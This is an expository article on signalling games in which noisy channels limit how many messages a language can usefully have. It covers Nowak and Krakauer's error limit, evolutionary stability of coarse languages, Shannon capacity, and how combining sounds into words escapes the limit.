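# Noise and coarse language: why errors in communication can favour a small set of messages

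## The basic model: a sender, a receiver and a channel that makes errors

A signalling game is a mathematical model of communication. The sender knows something about the world that the receiver needs to know, and can convey it only through a message with no meaning agreed in advance. The philosopher David Lewis introduced the game in his 1969 book *Convention* to answer the objection, made by W. V. Quine and others, that languages cannot be conventions because people could not have agreed on what words mean before they had words. As Pawlowitsch (2006) recounts in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, Lewis replied that a convention needs no founding agreement if it is self-enforcing, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it while everyone else keeps to it. The linguist James Hurford, and later Martin Nowak and David Krakauer in mathematical biology, independently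 developed equivalent games and used them to study how a population might come to share a language.

The *state* is what the sender knows and the receiver needs to know. The messages that a language uses make up its *repertoire*. A language is *coarse* if it has fewer messages than there are states, so that some states share a message or have none. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (Bauch, 2023) reviews the usual explanations of coarseness. The sender and the receiver may have conflicting interests, in which case the sender can benefit from being vague. Words may be in short supply or take effort to decode. Or the receiver may hear a different message from the one sent. The first two can each produce a coarse language even without errors, so they have to be excluded to isolate the effect of errors. *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (Hernández and von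 Stengel, 2014) does this by giving the two players a common interest in being understood. The question is then whether errors alone favour a small repertoire when both players want the same thing and messages take no effort to use.

### One round of the game

Suppose one monkey wants to warn another of a leopard or an eagle, and has two calls, A and B. Chance decides which predator is near. The sender picks a call, the wind may make it sound like the other call, and the receiver runs for the tree or the bush depending on what it heard. Both monkeys get one point if the receiver has guessed the predator correctly, and nothing otherwise.

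Plotkin and Nowak (2000), in *Language Evolution and Information Theory*, describe such a round with three tables of probabilities. The sender matrix P gives the probability Pᵢⱼ of sending message j in state i. The error matrix U gives the probability Uⱼₖ that the receiver hears k when the sender sent j, and this table is the *noisy channel*. The receiver matrix Q gives the probability Qₖᵢ of guessing state i after hearing k. Every row of every table sums to one. With a 10% chance of error and the obvious use of the two calls, the tables look like this:

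| Matrix | Given | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, the sender | leopard | send A: 1 | send B: 0 |
| | eagle | send A: 0 | send B: 1 |
| U, the channel | A sent | hear A: 0.9 | hear B: 0.1 |
| | B sent | hear A: 0.1 | hear B: 0.9 |
| Q, the receiver | A heard | guess leopard: 1 | guess eagle: 0 |
| | B heard | guess leopard: 0 | guess eagle: 1 |

The payoff of the language adds up, for each state, every route by which the receiver can end up with the right guess:

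F = Σ Pᵢⱼ Uⱼₖ Qₖᵢ, summed over all i, j and k.

For the leopard, only one sequence adds to F (send A, hear A, guess leopard), and it contributes 1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The eagle also contributes 0.9, so F = 1.8, compared with 2 for a perfect channel.

F is a total over states, roughly the number of states that the pair can communicate. Hofbauer and Huttegger (2015), in *Selection-Mutation Dynamics of Signaling Games*, divide this total by the number of states, which turns 1.8 into an average success rate of 0.9 when the states are equally likely. The choice doesn't matter while the number of states is fixed, but when that number grows, the total can rise even though each message becomes less reliable.

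### Best responses, equilibrium and babbling

A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against the other player's strategy. Hernández and von Stengel derive the receiver's best response from Bayes's rule. On hearing k, the receiver multiplies three numbers for each state: its prior probability, the payoff from guessing it correctly, and the probability of hearing k when the sender is reporting that state. The receiver then guesses the state with the largest product.

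Under this rule, the receiver should trust the calls when the predators are equally common, but not when one is rare. Suppose leopards make up 95% of the cases. After hearing B, the product for the leopard is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and the product for the eagle is 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the receiver should act as if there were a leopard even though it heard the eagle call. Always guessing leopard is right 95% of the time, while trusting the calls is right only 90% of the time. When eagles are rarer than errors, the eagle call is useless to the receiver, even if the sender makes it every time there is an eagle.

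The rule also requires the receiver to pick the most likely state every time, rather than guess each state in proportion to its probability. In an example with three objects from Plotkin and Nowak, a proportional guesser scored 1.96 out of 3 and a receiver who always picked the most likely object scored 2.35. Plotkin and Nowak then simulated 50 individuals who all started as proportional guessers and copied their receiver matrices with occasional mutations. Over 5,000 generations, the average payoff rose from 1.96 towards 2.35. So a population can find the best decoding by trial and error, at least when the sender's behaviour is fixed, as it was in that simulation.

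In each state, the sender's best response is the message that gives the receiver the best chance of guessing that state, given the channel's errors. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines an equilibrium as *strict* if a player who deviates alone ends up worse off. The two calls with equally common predators form a strict equilibrium because if the sender swaps the call for one predator, or the receiver swaps the reading of one call, the success rate in that case drops from 0.9 to 0.1.

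Every game of this kind also has a *babbling equilibrium*, in which the sender's message does not depend on the state and the receiver's action does not depend on the message. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver ignores the messages and the messages carry no information about the state. The receiver takes the *pooling action*, which is the best action given only the prior probabilities. In the two-call game, babbling earns F = 1, because the receiver always responds in the same way, and that response is right for one of the two predators.

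### Which languages a population can keep

Nash equilibrium is a weak test, since it lets babbling pass. Evolutionary models use tougher ones. Imagine a population in which everyone carries the same language L = (P, Q), plays sender half the time and receiver the other half, and leaves offspring in proportion to payoff. Then a few mutants turn up with another language L′. Write F(L, L′) for the payoff of someone using L who meets someone using L′. The language L is *evolutionarily stable* if, for every L′ different from L,

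- F(L, L) ≥ F(L′, L), and
- if these two are equal, then F(L, L′) > F(L′, L′).

In words, mutants do no better than residents when interacting with residents, and if they do equally well, residents do better than mutants when interacting with mutants. A language is *neutrally stable* if it meets the same conditions with ≥ in the second line. Mutants may then enter the population by drift, but selection does not make them take over.

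Babbling fails both tests in the two-call game. Suppose every resident always sends A and always guesses leopard, so two residents who meet earn 1. A mutant who uses the two calls properly also earns 1 with a resident. When the mutant sends, the resident guesses leopard, which earns 1 from leopards and nothing from eagles. When the mutant receives, it hears A nine times in ten whichever predator is present, so it earns 0.9 from leopards and 0.1 from eagles. But two mutants who meet earn 1.8, so the mutants spread.

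Less extreme failures are harder for evolution to remove. Pawlowitsch gives an example with three states, three messages and no transmission errors. In state 1, the sender sometimes uses message 1 and sometimes message 2. In states 2 and 3, the sender always uses message 3. The receiver takes messages 1 and 2 to mean state 1, and on receiving message 3 sometimes guesses state 2 and sometimes state 3. This earns 2 out of a possible 3, but it is neutrally stable, since no alternative best reply earns more than 2 with its own kind. The inefficiency persists because message 2 is already used as a synonym for message 1. If senders never used message 2 and receivers never guessed state 2, a mutant could use message 2 for state 2 and earn 3 with its own kind, at no loss against the residents.

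A coarse language can therefore persist without any noise. Pawlowitsch uses this to explain simulations by Nowak and Krakauer in which populations settled on languages that used one signal for several events and left other signals idle. So a simulated population that ends up with few words is weak evidence that *errors* favour few words, since it may have got stuck in such a language. However, Hofbauer and Huttegger found that in the game with three signals, a low, constant rate of mutation can move populations away from these languages, and that the stable resting points then lie close to the perfect languages.

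### Information and capacity

Payoff is one measure of how well a channel serves its users. Information theory has another, which does not depend on what the receiver wants to do with the message. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, motivates it with a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Subtracting the errors, which gives 990 digits a second, overstates the information received, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the noise were so strong that the output had nothing to do with the input, about half the digits would still be correct by chance. Subtracting the errors would then give a rate of 500 digits a second, even though the receiver could do just as well by flipping a coin.

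Shannon's correction is to subtract the receiver's remaining uncertainty. The uncertainty about a quantity X that takes its values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is its *entropy*, H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. If X is what the sender puts in and Y is what the receiver gets out, the *mutual information* is the uncertainty about X before Y arrives, minus the uncertainty that is left afterwards:

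I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

The rate is 919 bits a second for the line with 1% errors and, as it should be, zero for the line that is pure noise. It is also zero for babbling, even though babbling has a payoff of 1.

How much information gets through depends on how often the sender uses each message. The *capacity* C of a channel is the largest mutual information that any choice of those frequencies can achieve. Shannon's coding theorem gives the number its importance: by coding over long strings of messages, a sender can transmit at any rate below C with as few errors as desired. The two-call channel is what engineers call a binary symmetric channel, one that flips either symbol with the same probability f. Its capacity is

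C(f) = 1 − [f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f))].

MacKay (2003), in *Introduction to Information Theory*, calculates that a channel with f = 0.1 can carry 0.53 bits per use. A channel that transmits nine bits in ten correctly can therefore carry only a little over half as much information as an error-free one.

A call can carry information without improving the players' payoff. In the troop with 95% leopards, each call still carries about 0.12 bits, because hearing B raises the chance of an eagle from 5% to roughly one in three. That is still too low to change the receiver's guess, so the information adds no points. The repertoire that carries the most information therefore need not be the one that earns the players the most points, and vice versa.

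### Precision against reliability

The *precision* of a language is how finely it distinguishes states when the receiver hears every message correctly. Its *reliability* is the probability that the receiver understands a message as the sender meant it. On a noisy channel there is a trade-off between the two, and repetition is the simplest example. MacKay sends each binary digit three times over the channel with 10% errors and lets the receiver take a majority vote. The error rate falls from 10% to about 3%, but the rate of transmission falls to a third. Reducing the error rate to the 10⁻¹⁵ required for a disk drive would take about sixty repetitions.

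The same trade can be put in terms of repertoires. Give the monkeys three calls in a row, so that there are eight possible strings, and let there be eight equally likely states. They can use all eight strings, one per state. They can use only AAA and BBB, which noise seldom turns into each other, and leave six states without a message of their own. Or they can settle in between with four strings that differ from one another in two places. If the receiver always makes the likeliest guess, the arithmetic is:

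| Strings in use | Average reliability | Payoff F, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (AAA, BBB) | 97% | 1.94 |
| 4 (AAA, ABB, BAB, BBA) | 81% | 3.24 |
| 8 (all) | 73% | 5.83 |

Each time the repertoire grows, reliability drops but the payoff rises. There is a general reason why the payoff doesn't fall. Pawlowitsch shows that in the game without errors, the highest payoff a receiver can get from a sender matrix is the sum of its column maxima. With errors, the same holds for the product PU, whose rows list what the receiver will hear in each state. Suppose a state that the receiver never guesses is given its own message. The rows that contributed to the payoff don't change, so none of the maxima can fall, even if the new message is useless, like the eagle call in the leopard example.

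The argument assumes a *fixed channel*, whose error probabilities do not depend on which messages the language uses, and it assumes that all wrong guesses are equally bad. Plotkin and Nowak (2001), in *Major Transitions in Language Evolution*, conclude that when signals are easy to confuse, fewer and clearer ones can be better. For that to be true, at least one of the assumptions must be false. The first would fail if listeners never mistook a word they know for one that nobody uses, because dropping a message would then also remove the errors it caused. The second would fail if a wrong guess did more harm the further it was from the truth. A message that often led the receiver far astray could then do more harm than its occasional precision was worth.

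## Nowak and Krakauer's error limit: why more signals stop helping

In 1999 Martin Nowak and David Krakauer published *The Evolution of Language*, in which receivers in the signalling game can mistake one signal for another. A signal here is a message without parts, such as a single call. They found that these mistakes put a ceiling on the payoff of a language of single signals, however many signals it has. Later that year they worked out the mathematics with Andreas Dress and called the ceiling an *error limit*. Their model drops the assumption of a fixed channel, one of the two assumptions behind the argument that a larger repertoire never lowers the payoff. Instead, how often receivers mistake a signal depends on which other signals the language contains.

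### From similarity to error

The model starts from how alike the signals sound. Each pair of signals i and j has a *similarity* sᵢⱼ, a number from 0 (impossible to confuse) to 1 (impossible to tell apart), and every signal has similarity 1 to itself. Plotkin and Nowak turn similarities into error probabilities with the rule

Uᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ / Σₖ sᵢₖ,

where the sum runs over all the signals in the language, including i itself. The chance of hearing j when the sender sent i therefore depends on how similar i is to j compared with everything else the receiver might have heard.

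Suppose a troop of monkeys has three calls. A and B sound alike, with a similarity of 0.5, and C has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. When the sender calls A, the similarities add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, so the receiver hears A with probability 1/1.6, or about 63%, B with probability 31% and C with probability 6%. When the sender calls C, the similarities add up to only 1.2, so the receiver hears it correctly 83% of the time.

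If the troop stops using call B, the sum for A drops from 1.6 to 1.1, and the receiver hears A correctly 91% of the time. A sounds the same and the monkeys hear no better, but the receiver has one fewer call to confuse with A. This is *repertoire-dependent noise*, where dropping a signal from the language also removes the errors it caused.

The rule makes sense for a listener who hears an unclear sound and picks one of the calls it knows, but it makes less sense for a fixed channel, where the wind turns A into B whether or not anyone uses B.

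### The ceiling

Suppose that everyone shares a one-to-one language, with one signal for each state and one state for each signal. In the payoff formula of the basic model, only the routes on which the receiver hears exactly what the sender sent still lead to a right guess, so the payoff is the sum of the diagonal entries of the error matrix:

F = Σᵢ Uᵢᵢ = Σᵢ (1 / Σₖ sᵢₖ).

The arithmetic is easiest when any two different signals have the same similarity e (an ordinary number between 0 and 1 here, not the constant 2.718). Each signal then has a similarity of 1 to itself and e to each of the n − 1 others, which gives

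F = n / (1 + (n − 1)e).

A new signal adds one to the top of this fraction and e to the bottom. It brings one more state within reach of the language and makes every existing signal a little less reliable. As n grows, F rises towards 1/e and never gets there. With e = 0.2 the ceiling is 5:

| Signals | Reliability of each | Payoff F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 83% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.14 |
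| 5 | 56% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 36% | 3.57 |
| 20 | 21% | 4.17 |
| 100 | 5% | 4.81 |

Going from n signals to n + 1 raises the payoff by (1 − e) / [(1 + (n − 1)e)(1 + ne)]. This gain is positive whenever e is below 1, but it shrinks roughly as 1/n². In the example, the second signal adds 0.67, the eleventh adds 0.095 and the hundred-and-first adds less than 0.002.

This is a limit on the payoff, not on the number of signals, and even the hundredth signal still helps slightly. The conclusion also depends on adding up the payoff over states. Scoring the same languages by their average success rate (the middle column) would favour the language with one signal, which the receiver never mishears. Neither way of scoring favours a repertoire of moderate size.

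Treating all signals as equally similar is a simplification, because an animal with a limited vocal range can't keep adding calls that are as distinct from the old ones as those are from each other. Suppose instead that each signal is a point on a line from 0 to 1, which could represent pitch, and that the similarity of two signals at distance d is exp(−a·d), where a measures how sharp the receiver's hearing is. For this case, Plotkin and Nowak report a ceiling of 1 + a/2, wherever the signals are on the line.

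With a = 10, the ceiling on the payoff is 6. Three evenly spaced signals give a payoff of 2.97, six give 4.80 and eleven give 5.58. Even an unlimited number of evenly spaced signals gives only about 5.7. Getting closer to 6 requires crowding extra signals at the two ends of the line, where a signal has neighbours on only one side. Sharper hearing helps much more than a larger repertoire, since doubling a from 10 to 20 raises the ceiling from 6 to 11.

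Dress and Nowak proved in 2000 that this kind of ceiling also exists for signals that don't lie on a line and for similarity that doesn't fall exponentially with distance. As Plotkin and Nowak state the theorem, the signals can be points in any *precompact* space, meaning one that a finite number of patches can cover however small the patches are, and similarity can be any decreasing function of distance. The ceiling depends on the space and the function, not on the number of signals.

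The total payoff must have a ceiling, however many signals the language uses. We can cover the space with N patches, each so small that any two signals in the same patch have a similarity of at least some positive number c. If a patch contains k signals, the denominator of each signal's reliability is at least k·c, so its reliability is at most 1/(k·c). Together the k signals contribute at most 1/c, however large k is, so the whole language earns at most N/c. For the line with a = 10, ten patches of length 0.1 give a bound of about 27. This is far above the true ceiling of 6, but any finite bound is enough to show that a ceiling exists.

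Once signals have positions, adding one can also lower the total score. Suppose there are two calls that the receiver never confuses, which together score 2. Add a third call halfway between them, with a similarity of 0.5 to each. The receiver now interprets each old call correctly 67% of the time and the new one 50% of the time, so the total falls to 1.83. Even when all states are equally valuable, two clear signals can therefore be better than three if the third has to sit where it is easily confused with the others.

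### When some states matter more than others

A more general reason for a small repertoire appears when correct guesses are not all worth the same. Let the states have values v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on, in descending order. The value of a state can combine how often it comes up with how much a correct guess is then worth. A language with n signals names the n most valuable states and ignores the rest. If any two signals again have similarity e, it earns

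Fₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / (1 + (n − 1)e).

To see whether one more state is worth naming, write the payoff of the larger language in terms of the smaller one:

(1 + ne)·Fₙ₊₁ = (1 + (n − 1)e)·Fₙ + vₙ₊₁.

Subtracting (1 + ne)·Fₙ from both sides and dividing by (1 + ne) gives

Fₙ₊₁ − Fₙ = (vₙ₊₁ − e·Fₙ) / (1 + ne).

Naming state n + 1 raises the payoff only if the state's value, vₙ₊₁, is more than e times Fₙ, the payoff from the existing language. The new signal makes the existing ones harder to hear, so the higher the existing payoff, the more there is to lose and the more valuable the new state has to be.

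Take four states worth 10, 6, 3 and 1. The table gives the payoff for each size of repertoire at three levels of similarity:

| Signals | e = 0.05 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 15.24 | 13.33 | 11.43 |
| 3 | 17.27 | 13.57 | 10.56 |
| 4 | 17.39 | 12.50 | 9.09 |

The best repertoire has four signals at e = 0.05, three at e = 0.2 and two at e = 0.4. The rule gives the same answers without the table. At e = 0.2, two signals yield 13.33, so a third state must be worth more than 2.67 to be added, and it is worth 3. Three signals yield 13.57, so a fourth state must be worth more than 2.71, but it is worth only 1. If e is above 0.6, even the second state is worth too little to add, so the best language has a single signal and the receiver always guesses the most valuable state, which amounts to babbling.

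It is safe to stop at the first state that fails. For the larger language, Fₙ₊₁ is a weighted average of Fₙ and vₙ₊₁/e. If the added state fails, vₙ₊₁/e is no higher than Fₙ, so Fₙ₊₁ is at least vₙ₊₁/e. The next state is worth no more than the one that failed, so vₙ₊₂/e is no higher than Fₙ₊₁ and that state fails too.

In the table, the receiver takes every signal at face value, which isn't always the best response. With four signals and e = 0.4, a receiver who hears the fourth call should guess the first state, because ten points at a similarity of 0.4 outweigh one point at a similarity of 1. Decoding this way raises the payoff of the four-signal language from 9.09 to 10.91, but two signals still do better, at 11.43. It reduces the loss from surplus signals but never makes one worth adding. A signal that the receiver overrules in this way contributes e·v₁, and the existing language's payoff,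 Fₙ, is already at least v₁, so the new signal's contribution can't exceed the threshold of e·Fₙ.

The same inequality explains the ceiling. If every state is worth 1, the next state is worth naming as long as e·Fₙ is below 1, which is always true because Fₙ stays below 1/e. Unequal values alone don't guarantee a finite best number of states. Suppose one state is worth 3, an endless supply of others is worth 1 each, and e = 0.2. The payoff then rises towards 5 without reaching it, so every further state is still worth naming. A finite best number is guaranteed if the values fall towards zero, because a state worth less than e times the most valuable one is never worth naming.

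Plotkin and Nowak link the falling payoff to unequal values, but other accounts don't distinguish the ceiling on payoff from the optimal number of signals. *Effects of noise on the grammar of language* credits Nowak and Krakauer with showing that evolution favours a restriction to finitely many messages. Zuidema and de Boer (2006), in *The Evolution of Combinatorial Phonology*, describe the error limit as a limit on the number of sounds a language can use. These descriptions fit the model with unequal values. When values are equal and all signals are equally similar, the model has a ceiling on payoff but no optimal number of signals.

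As evidence that the limit holds in nature, Plotkin and Nowak mention birds with alarm calls for a few predators and vervet monkeys with a handful of signals, the best studied of which stand for leopards, eagles and snakes. They say human language escapes the limit by combining sounds into words. The animal repertoires fit the model, but they would also fit others. A monkey that faces three kinds of predator might have three alarm calls even if its hearing were perfect. Better evidence would be a case where animals would benefit from having a call for something and could make one, but don't because it would sound too much like their existing calls.

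### Can selection find the best language?

The calculations so far compare whole populations, each with its own shared language. But selection works on individuals, and a mutant with a better language may have nobody who understands it. Zuidema and de Boer therefore argue that a theory should show both that one repertoire beats another and that each step towards the better repertoire can spread while it is still rare. They call this second requirement the invasibility constraint.

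Suppose the four states in the example are instead worth 10, 6, 3 and 2.4, with e = 0.2. The population earns 13.38 with four signals and 13.57 with three, so it would be better off without the fourth. But a mutant sender who stops using the fourth signal gains nothing, because the other monkeys still listen for that signal and mistake other calls for it, and the mutant can no longer announce the fourth state. A mutant listener who did not recognise the fourth signal, and so never mistook another call for it, would earn 13.57 as a listener among residents who earn 13.38. Selection could then reduce the number of signals through the listeners, provided that the confusion arises within each listener. Plotkin and Nowak give the whole population a single error table, which leaves open whether it does.

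Most proven results about populations concern the game without transmission errors. Trapa and Nowak showed in 2000 that a language is a strict Nash equilibrium if and only if there are as many signals as states, the sender uses exactly one signal for each state, and the receiver reads each signal back as the state it stands for. Pawlowitsch notes that only these languages are evolutionarily stable, and that Karl Wärneryd had proved a similar result in 1993 for players who don't randomise.

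No coarse language can pass this test, with or without noise. If the receiver never guesses some state, what the sender does in that state makes no difference, so a mutant who does something else there does exactly as well as the residents. The small repertoires that do best when values are unequal can therefore be neutrally stable at most, because selection doesn't remove variation in how individuals treat the states they have no signal for.

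Noise also means that a strict equilibrium need not be the best language. In the earlier example, the three calls A, B and C have reliabilities of 63%, 63% and 83%. If one state is worth 1.5 and the other two are worth 1 each, the best language uses the clear call C for the valuable state and scores 2.50. A language that uses A for the valuable state scores only 2.40, but it is also a strict equilibrium, because everyone else would misunderstand a mutant who used C for that state. Without errors, all signals are equally clear, so it doesn't matter which signal is used for which state.

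Even in the error-free game, populations don't always find a perfect language. *The Evolutionary Language Game* (Nowak, Plotkin and Krakauer, 1999) simulated populations of 100 individuals with five signals for five objects. The individuals started with random languages and had children in proportion to their payoff, and each child learned by sampling its parent's signal for every object between one and ten times. All the populations settled on a common language. Many reached the maximum payoff of 5, but some stopped at 4 and a few at 3. In a typical failure, two signals meant the same object while a third stood for two objects.

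The way children learn partly explains this. If a parent uses one signal for two objects, the child observes and copies that usage. If a parent alternates between two signals for one object, the child will usually observe one more often than the other, and over generations the imbalance grows until one signal disappears. Copying therefore removes synonyms but not homonyms. Nowak and colleagues use this to explain why most common words have several meanings while exact synonyms are rare.

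By Trapa and Nowak's theorem, a language with homonyms can't be evolutionarily stable, though it can be neutrally stable, as in the earlier example with three states. Pawlowitsch showed that it is neutrally stable exactly when no two signals are both shared by the same two events and no signal is unused while the receiver never infers some event. Neutral stability in this game is equivalent to a form of dynamic stability in which a population that starts nearby stays nearby, so selection alone doesn't eliminate these languages. Huttegger (2007) likewise found that, except in one special case, selection leads to partial communication with positive probability.

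Finite populations with rare mutations behave differently. In the model of Fox, Touri and Shamma (2013), in *Dynamics in atomic signaling games*, each player occasionally revises its language, usually by copying whoever has the highest payoff, but with a small probability ε by switching to a random language close to its own. They proved that as ε goes to zero, the population spends almost all of its time in states where everyone shares one efficient language, meaning one that communicates as many objects as the numbers of signals and objects allow. Over time, the population drifts from one such language to another. The theorem covers only long-run behaviour, and doesn't give the time a population might first spend in an inefficient language.

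The proof starts from the fact that when a player changes language, its own payoff changes by the same amount as half the sum of everybody's payoffs. A switch that benefits the player therefore benefits the population. This would still hold with errors in the channel, as long as everyone shared the same fixed error table, because it requires only that both parties to a conversation earn the same payoff. The rest of the proof is harder to extend to errors, because Fox and colleagues rely on moves from one shared language to another that a single mutant can start. In the example with calls A, B and C, a single mutant in a large population can't start a move away from the inferior language, because it does strictly worse than everyone around it.

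| Work | Errors in the channel? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Nowak, Krakauer and Dress | Yes | A ceiling on the payoff of single signals |
| Trapa and Nowak | No | Only one-to-one languages are strict equilibria |
| Nowak and colleagues | No, but errors in learning | Populations often reach the best language, but not always |
| Pawlowitsch | No | Selection can leave a population with an inefficient language |
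| Fox and colleagues | No | With rare mutations, efficient languages prevail in the long run |

The learning errors in the table differ from errors in the channel, and they had the opposite effect on the repertoire. Nowak and colleagues let each child occasionally record a random signal instead of the one it had observed. Error rates of 0.01% and 0.1% made little difference. At 1%, every simulated population reached the best language, which used all five signals, presumably because the mistakes moved populations out of inferior languages where they would otherwise have stuck. Noise in a model of language can therefore lead to more messages or fewer, depending on whether it affects learning or the channel.

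The argument for a small repertoire rests on comparing payoffs under the similarity rule. None of the results without channel errors supports the claim that selection favours few signals. Where those results predict efficiency, they predict that a population will use every signal it has, up to the number of objects. Selection would plausibly take a population to the best repertoire size, since payoffs drive reproduction in all these models, but this doesn't follow from theorems about a game in which nobody mishears.

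### Arbitrary numbers and missing tests

Watumull and Hauser (2014), in *Conceptual and empirical problems with game theoretic approaches to language evolution*, reject this family of models. They object that the probabilities in the matrices are arbitrary, so a modeller could choose others and get different but equally plausible results. They add that the models had not led to any empirical studies. They also argue that the models confuse language, which they regard as a computational system in the brain, with communication, which is one use of it.

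The complaint about arbitrary numbers is weaker for the sender and receiver matrices than for the similarities. Nowak and colleagues started their simulated populations from random matrices, which then changed through selection and learning, and the theorems of Trapa and Nowak and of Pawlowitsch cover all possible matrices. As for the similarities, the existence of a ceiling doesn't depend on their particular values, since the theorem of Dress and Nowak holds for any decreasing similarity function on any precompact space. But the height of the ceiling and the best repertoire size do. In the example with four states, moving e from 0.05 to 0.4 cut the best repertoire from four signals to two. Without a measurement of e, one can fit the model to almost any small vocabulary after the fact.

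The similarities between signals can at least be measured. Zuidema and de Boer describe how, in 1972, Johan Liljencrants and Björn Lindblom calculated the perceptual distance between vowels from the two lowest peaks in their frequency spectra. Liljencrants and Lindblom then had a computer shift a set of vowels, keeping each change that made them easier to tell apart, and the resulting arrangements compared well with the vowel systems of real languages. They scored each arrangement by adding up the inverse squares of the distances. Zuidema and de Boer argue that the average probability of confusion would be a better criterion, and this is close to what the error limit uses. The vowel work gives the model only partial empirical support, because the simulations took the number of vowels as given and calculated only their positions. To test the error limit itself, one would have to estimate the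 similarities among an animal's calls and the values of the things they signal, and then predict how many calls there should be.

The criticism that the models are untested has also become weaker since 2014. *Orangutan information broadcast via consonant-like and vowel-like calls breaches mathematical models* examines the related prediction that words and grammar arose to reduce errors in the channel. It notes that research on the origin of language had virtually ignored that channel, and it reports calls that don't behave as the models require. This result counts against the theory, but it also shows that fieldwork can test it.

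Watumull and Hauser have a point about language and communication, but it does little to weaken the error limit. A game with a table of calls and meanings can't explain how the brain came to handle syntax. The error limit, however, is about single signals with no internal structure, and it seems fair to assume that alarm calls are for communication.

Another objection, from within biology, concerns the mathematics. *The evolution of functionally referential meaning in a structured world* (2007) criticises models in this tradition for assuming that each situation calls for one response and that all others are equally inappropriate. In the wild, some mistakes are nearly harmless. A monkey that confuses the calls for two climbing predators may still do the right thing.

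The ceiling depends on this assumption. In the line example with a = 10, suppose a signal at each point stands for the state at the same point, such as the distance to a source of food, and any guess within 0.1 of the truth counts as correct. With a very large number of evenly spaced signals, the receiver still guesses within that margin at least 63% of the time. The average success rate levels off instead of falling towards zero, so the total payoff grows in proportion to the number of signals, with no ceiling. Plotkin and Nowak mention that bees communicate with a three-dimensional analogue system rather than a list of separate calls. A bee that slightly misreads a dance presumably still flies to roughly the right place, so confusion between neighbouring signals gives bees little reason to use only a few.

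## Building words from sounds: how combination escapes the limit

An animal that has run out of distinct calls can string together the ones it has. Plotkin and Nowak treat a word as a string of l sounds, which linguists call phonemes, taken from an alphabet of m sounds. There are mˡ such strings, so 20 sounds make 400 strings of length two and 3.2 million of length five. The language uses some of these strings as words, one for each state that speakers can name, and the rest are unused.

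A table V gives the probability that the receiver hears sound j when the sender makes sound i. The table is the same for everyone in the population because they have the same kind of mouth and ears. The probability of hearing one word as another is the product of the probabilities for its sounds. If a receiver hears m as p 21% of the time and hears a correctly 90% of the time, *ma* is heard as *pa* with probability 0.21 × 0.90, or about 19%. Multiplying assumes that errors affect each sound independently, which would not be true if a thunderclap drowned out a whole word.

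An error can turn a word into a string that means nothing in the language, so the receiver matrix Q needs a row for every possible string. The channel is fixed because V is the same whichever strings serve as words. Dropping a word therefore doesn't remove the errors it caused, unlike dropping a call in the model of single signals.

### Using every string

Nowak, Krakauer and Dress had published a simpler version in 1999, in which the language uses all mˡ strings as words. The payoff is then easy to calculate if receivers take every word at face value. A word's reliability is the product of the reliabilities of its sounds, and adding up these products over all possible strings gives

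F(words of length l) = (F of the single sounds)ˡ.

Take five sounds, any two of which have a similarity of 0.2:

| Sounds per word | Words | Reliability | Payoff F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 56% | 2.78 |
| 2 | 25 | 31% | 7.72 |
| 3 | 125 | 17% | 21.4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 5% | 165 |

The error limit still applies to single sounds, but it now restricts only how much each extra position in a word multiplies the payoff. Doubling the alphabet to ten sounds would raise the payoff of single signals from 2.78 to 3.57, while doubling the length of the words would square the payoff of the words.

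The last row is hard to recognise as a language, though, because receivers misunderstand 95% of what they hear. The payoff is high only because there are so many words, each of which is occasionally understood. In Plotkin and Nowak's more general model, the language can leave strings unused, which makes it possible to have many words and still understand them.

### Shannon's theorem and its converse

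Their model has the same parts as the communication system that Shannon described in 1948:

| Shannon's system | The language model |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | The m sounds |
| Codewords | The strings used as words |
| Encoder | The sender matrix P |
| Noisy channel | The table of sound errors V |
| Decoder | The receiver matrix Q |

Shannon's encoder and decoder never randomise, so the match is exact only when every entry of P and Q is 0 or 1. Some language of this kind always achieves the highest payoff, so this restriction doesn't lower the maximum.

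Shannon's noisy coding theorem covers any channel with a capacity C above zero whose errors are independent from one symbol to the next. For any rate R below C, there is a sequence of codes, one for each length l, such that

- the code of length l has about 2^(R·l) codewords, and
- its average probability of error is at most A·exp(−B·l), where A and B are positive constants that depend only on the channel and on R.

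As words get longer, their number can therefore grow exponentially while the chance of misunderstanding one shrinks exponentially. The converse, which Plotkin and Nowak cite from Jacob Wolfowitz (1961), is that at any rate above C, the probability of error approaches one as words get longer.

A counting argument makes both halves plausible. Noise can turn a long word of l sounds into many different strings, but nearly all of the probability falls on about 2^(l·H(Y|X)) of them, where X is the sound sent and Y the sound heard. The receiver is likely to hear only about 2^(l·H(Y)) different strings in total. Dividing the second number by the first gives the number of words that fit without their likely mishearings overlapping, which is about 2^(C·l) at the best choice of sound frequencies. With more words than that, some of the likely mishearings must overlap. Shannon's proof picks the words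 at random and shows that they are usually far enough apart.

To carry the theorem over to language, Plotkin and Nowak need to connect the probability of error with the payoff. Suppose there are n states, each with its own word, and let eᵢ be the probability that the receiver misunderstands word i. The payoff adds up the probabilities of being understood, so

F = (1 − e₁) + (1 − e₂) + … + (1 − eₙ) = n(1 − e),

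where e is the average probability of error. Putting in Shannon's numbers, F is at least 2^(R·l) × (1 − A·exp(−B·l)), rounding aside, which grows exponentially with the length of the words.

The payoff of the language that uses every string also grows exponentially, and it grows faster than a reliable language's. The channel with five sounds has a capacity of about 0.44 bits per sound, so a reliable language can multiply its vocabulary by at most 2^0.44, or 1.36, for each sound it adds to its words. The language that uses every string multiplies its payoff by 2.78. Shannon's theorem adds reliability, but reliability raises the measure F only by increasing the number of states communicated correctly.

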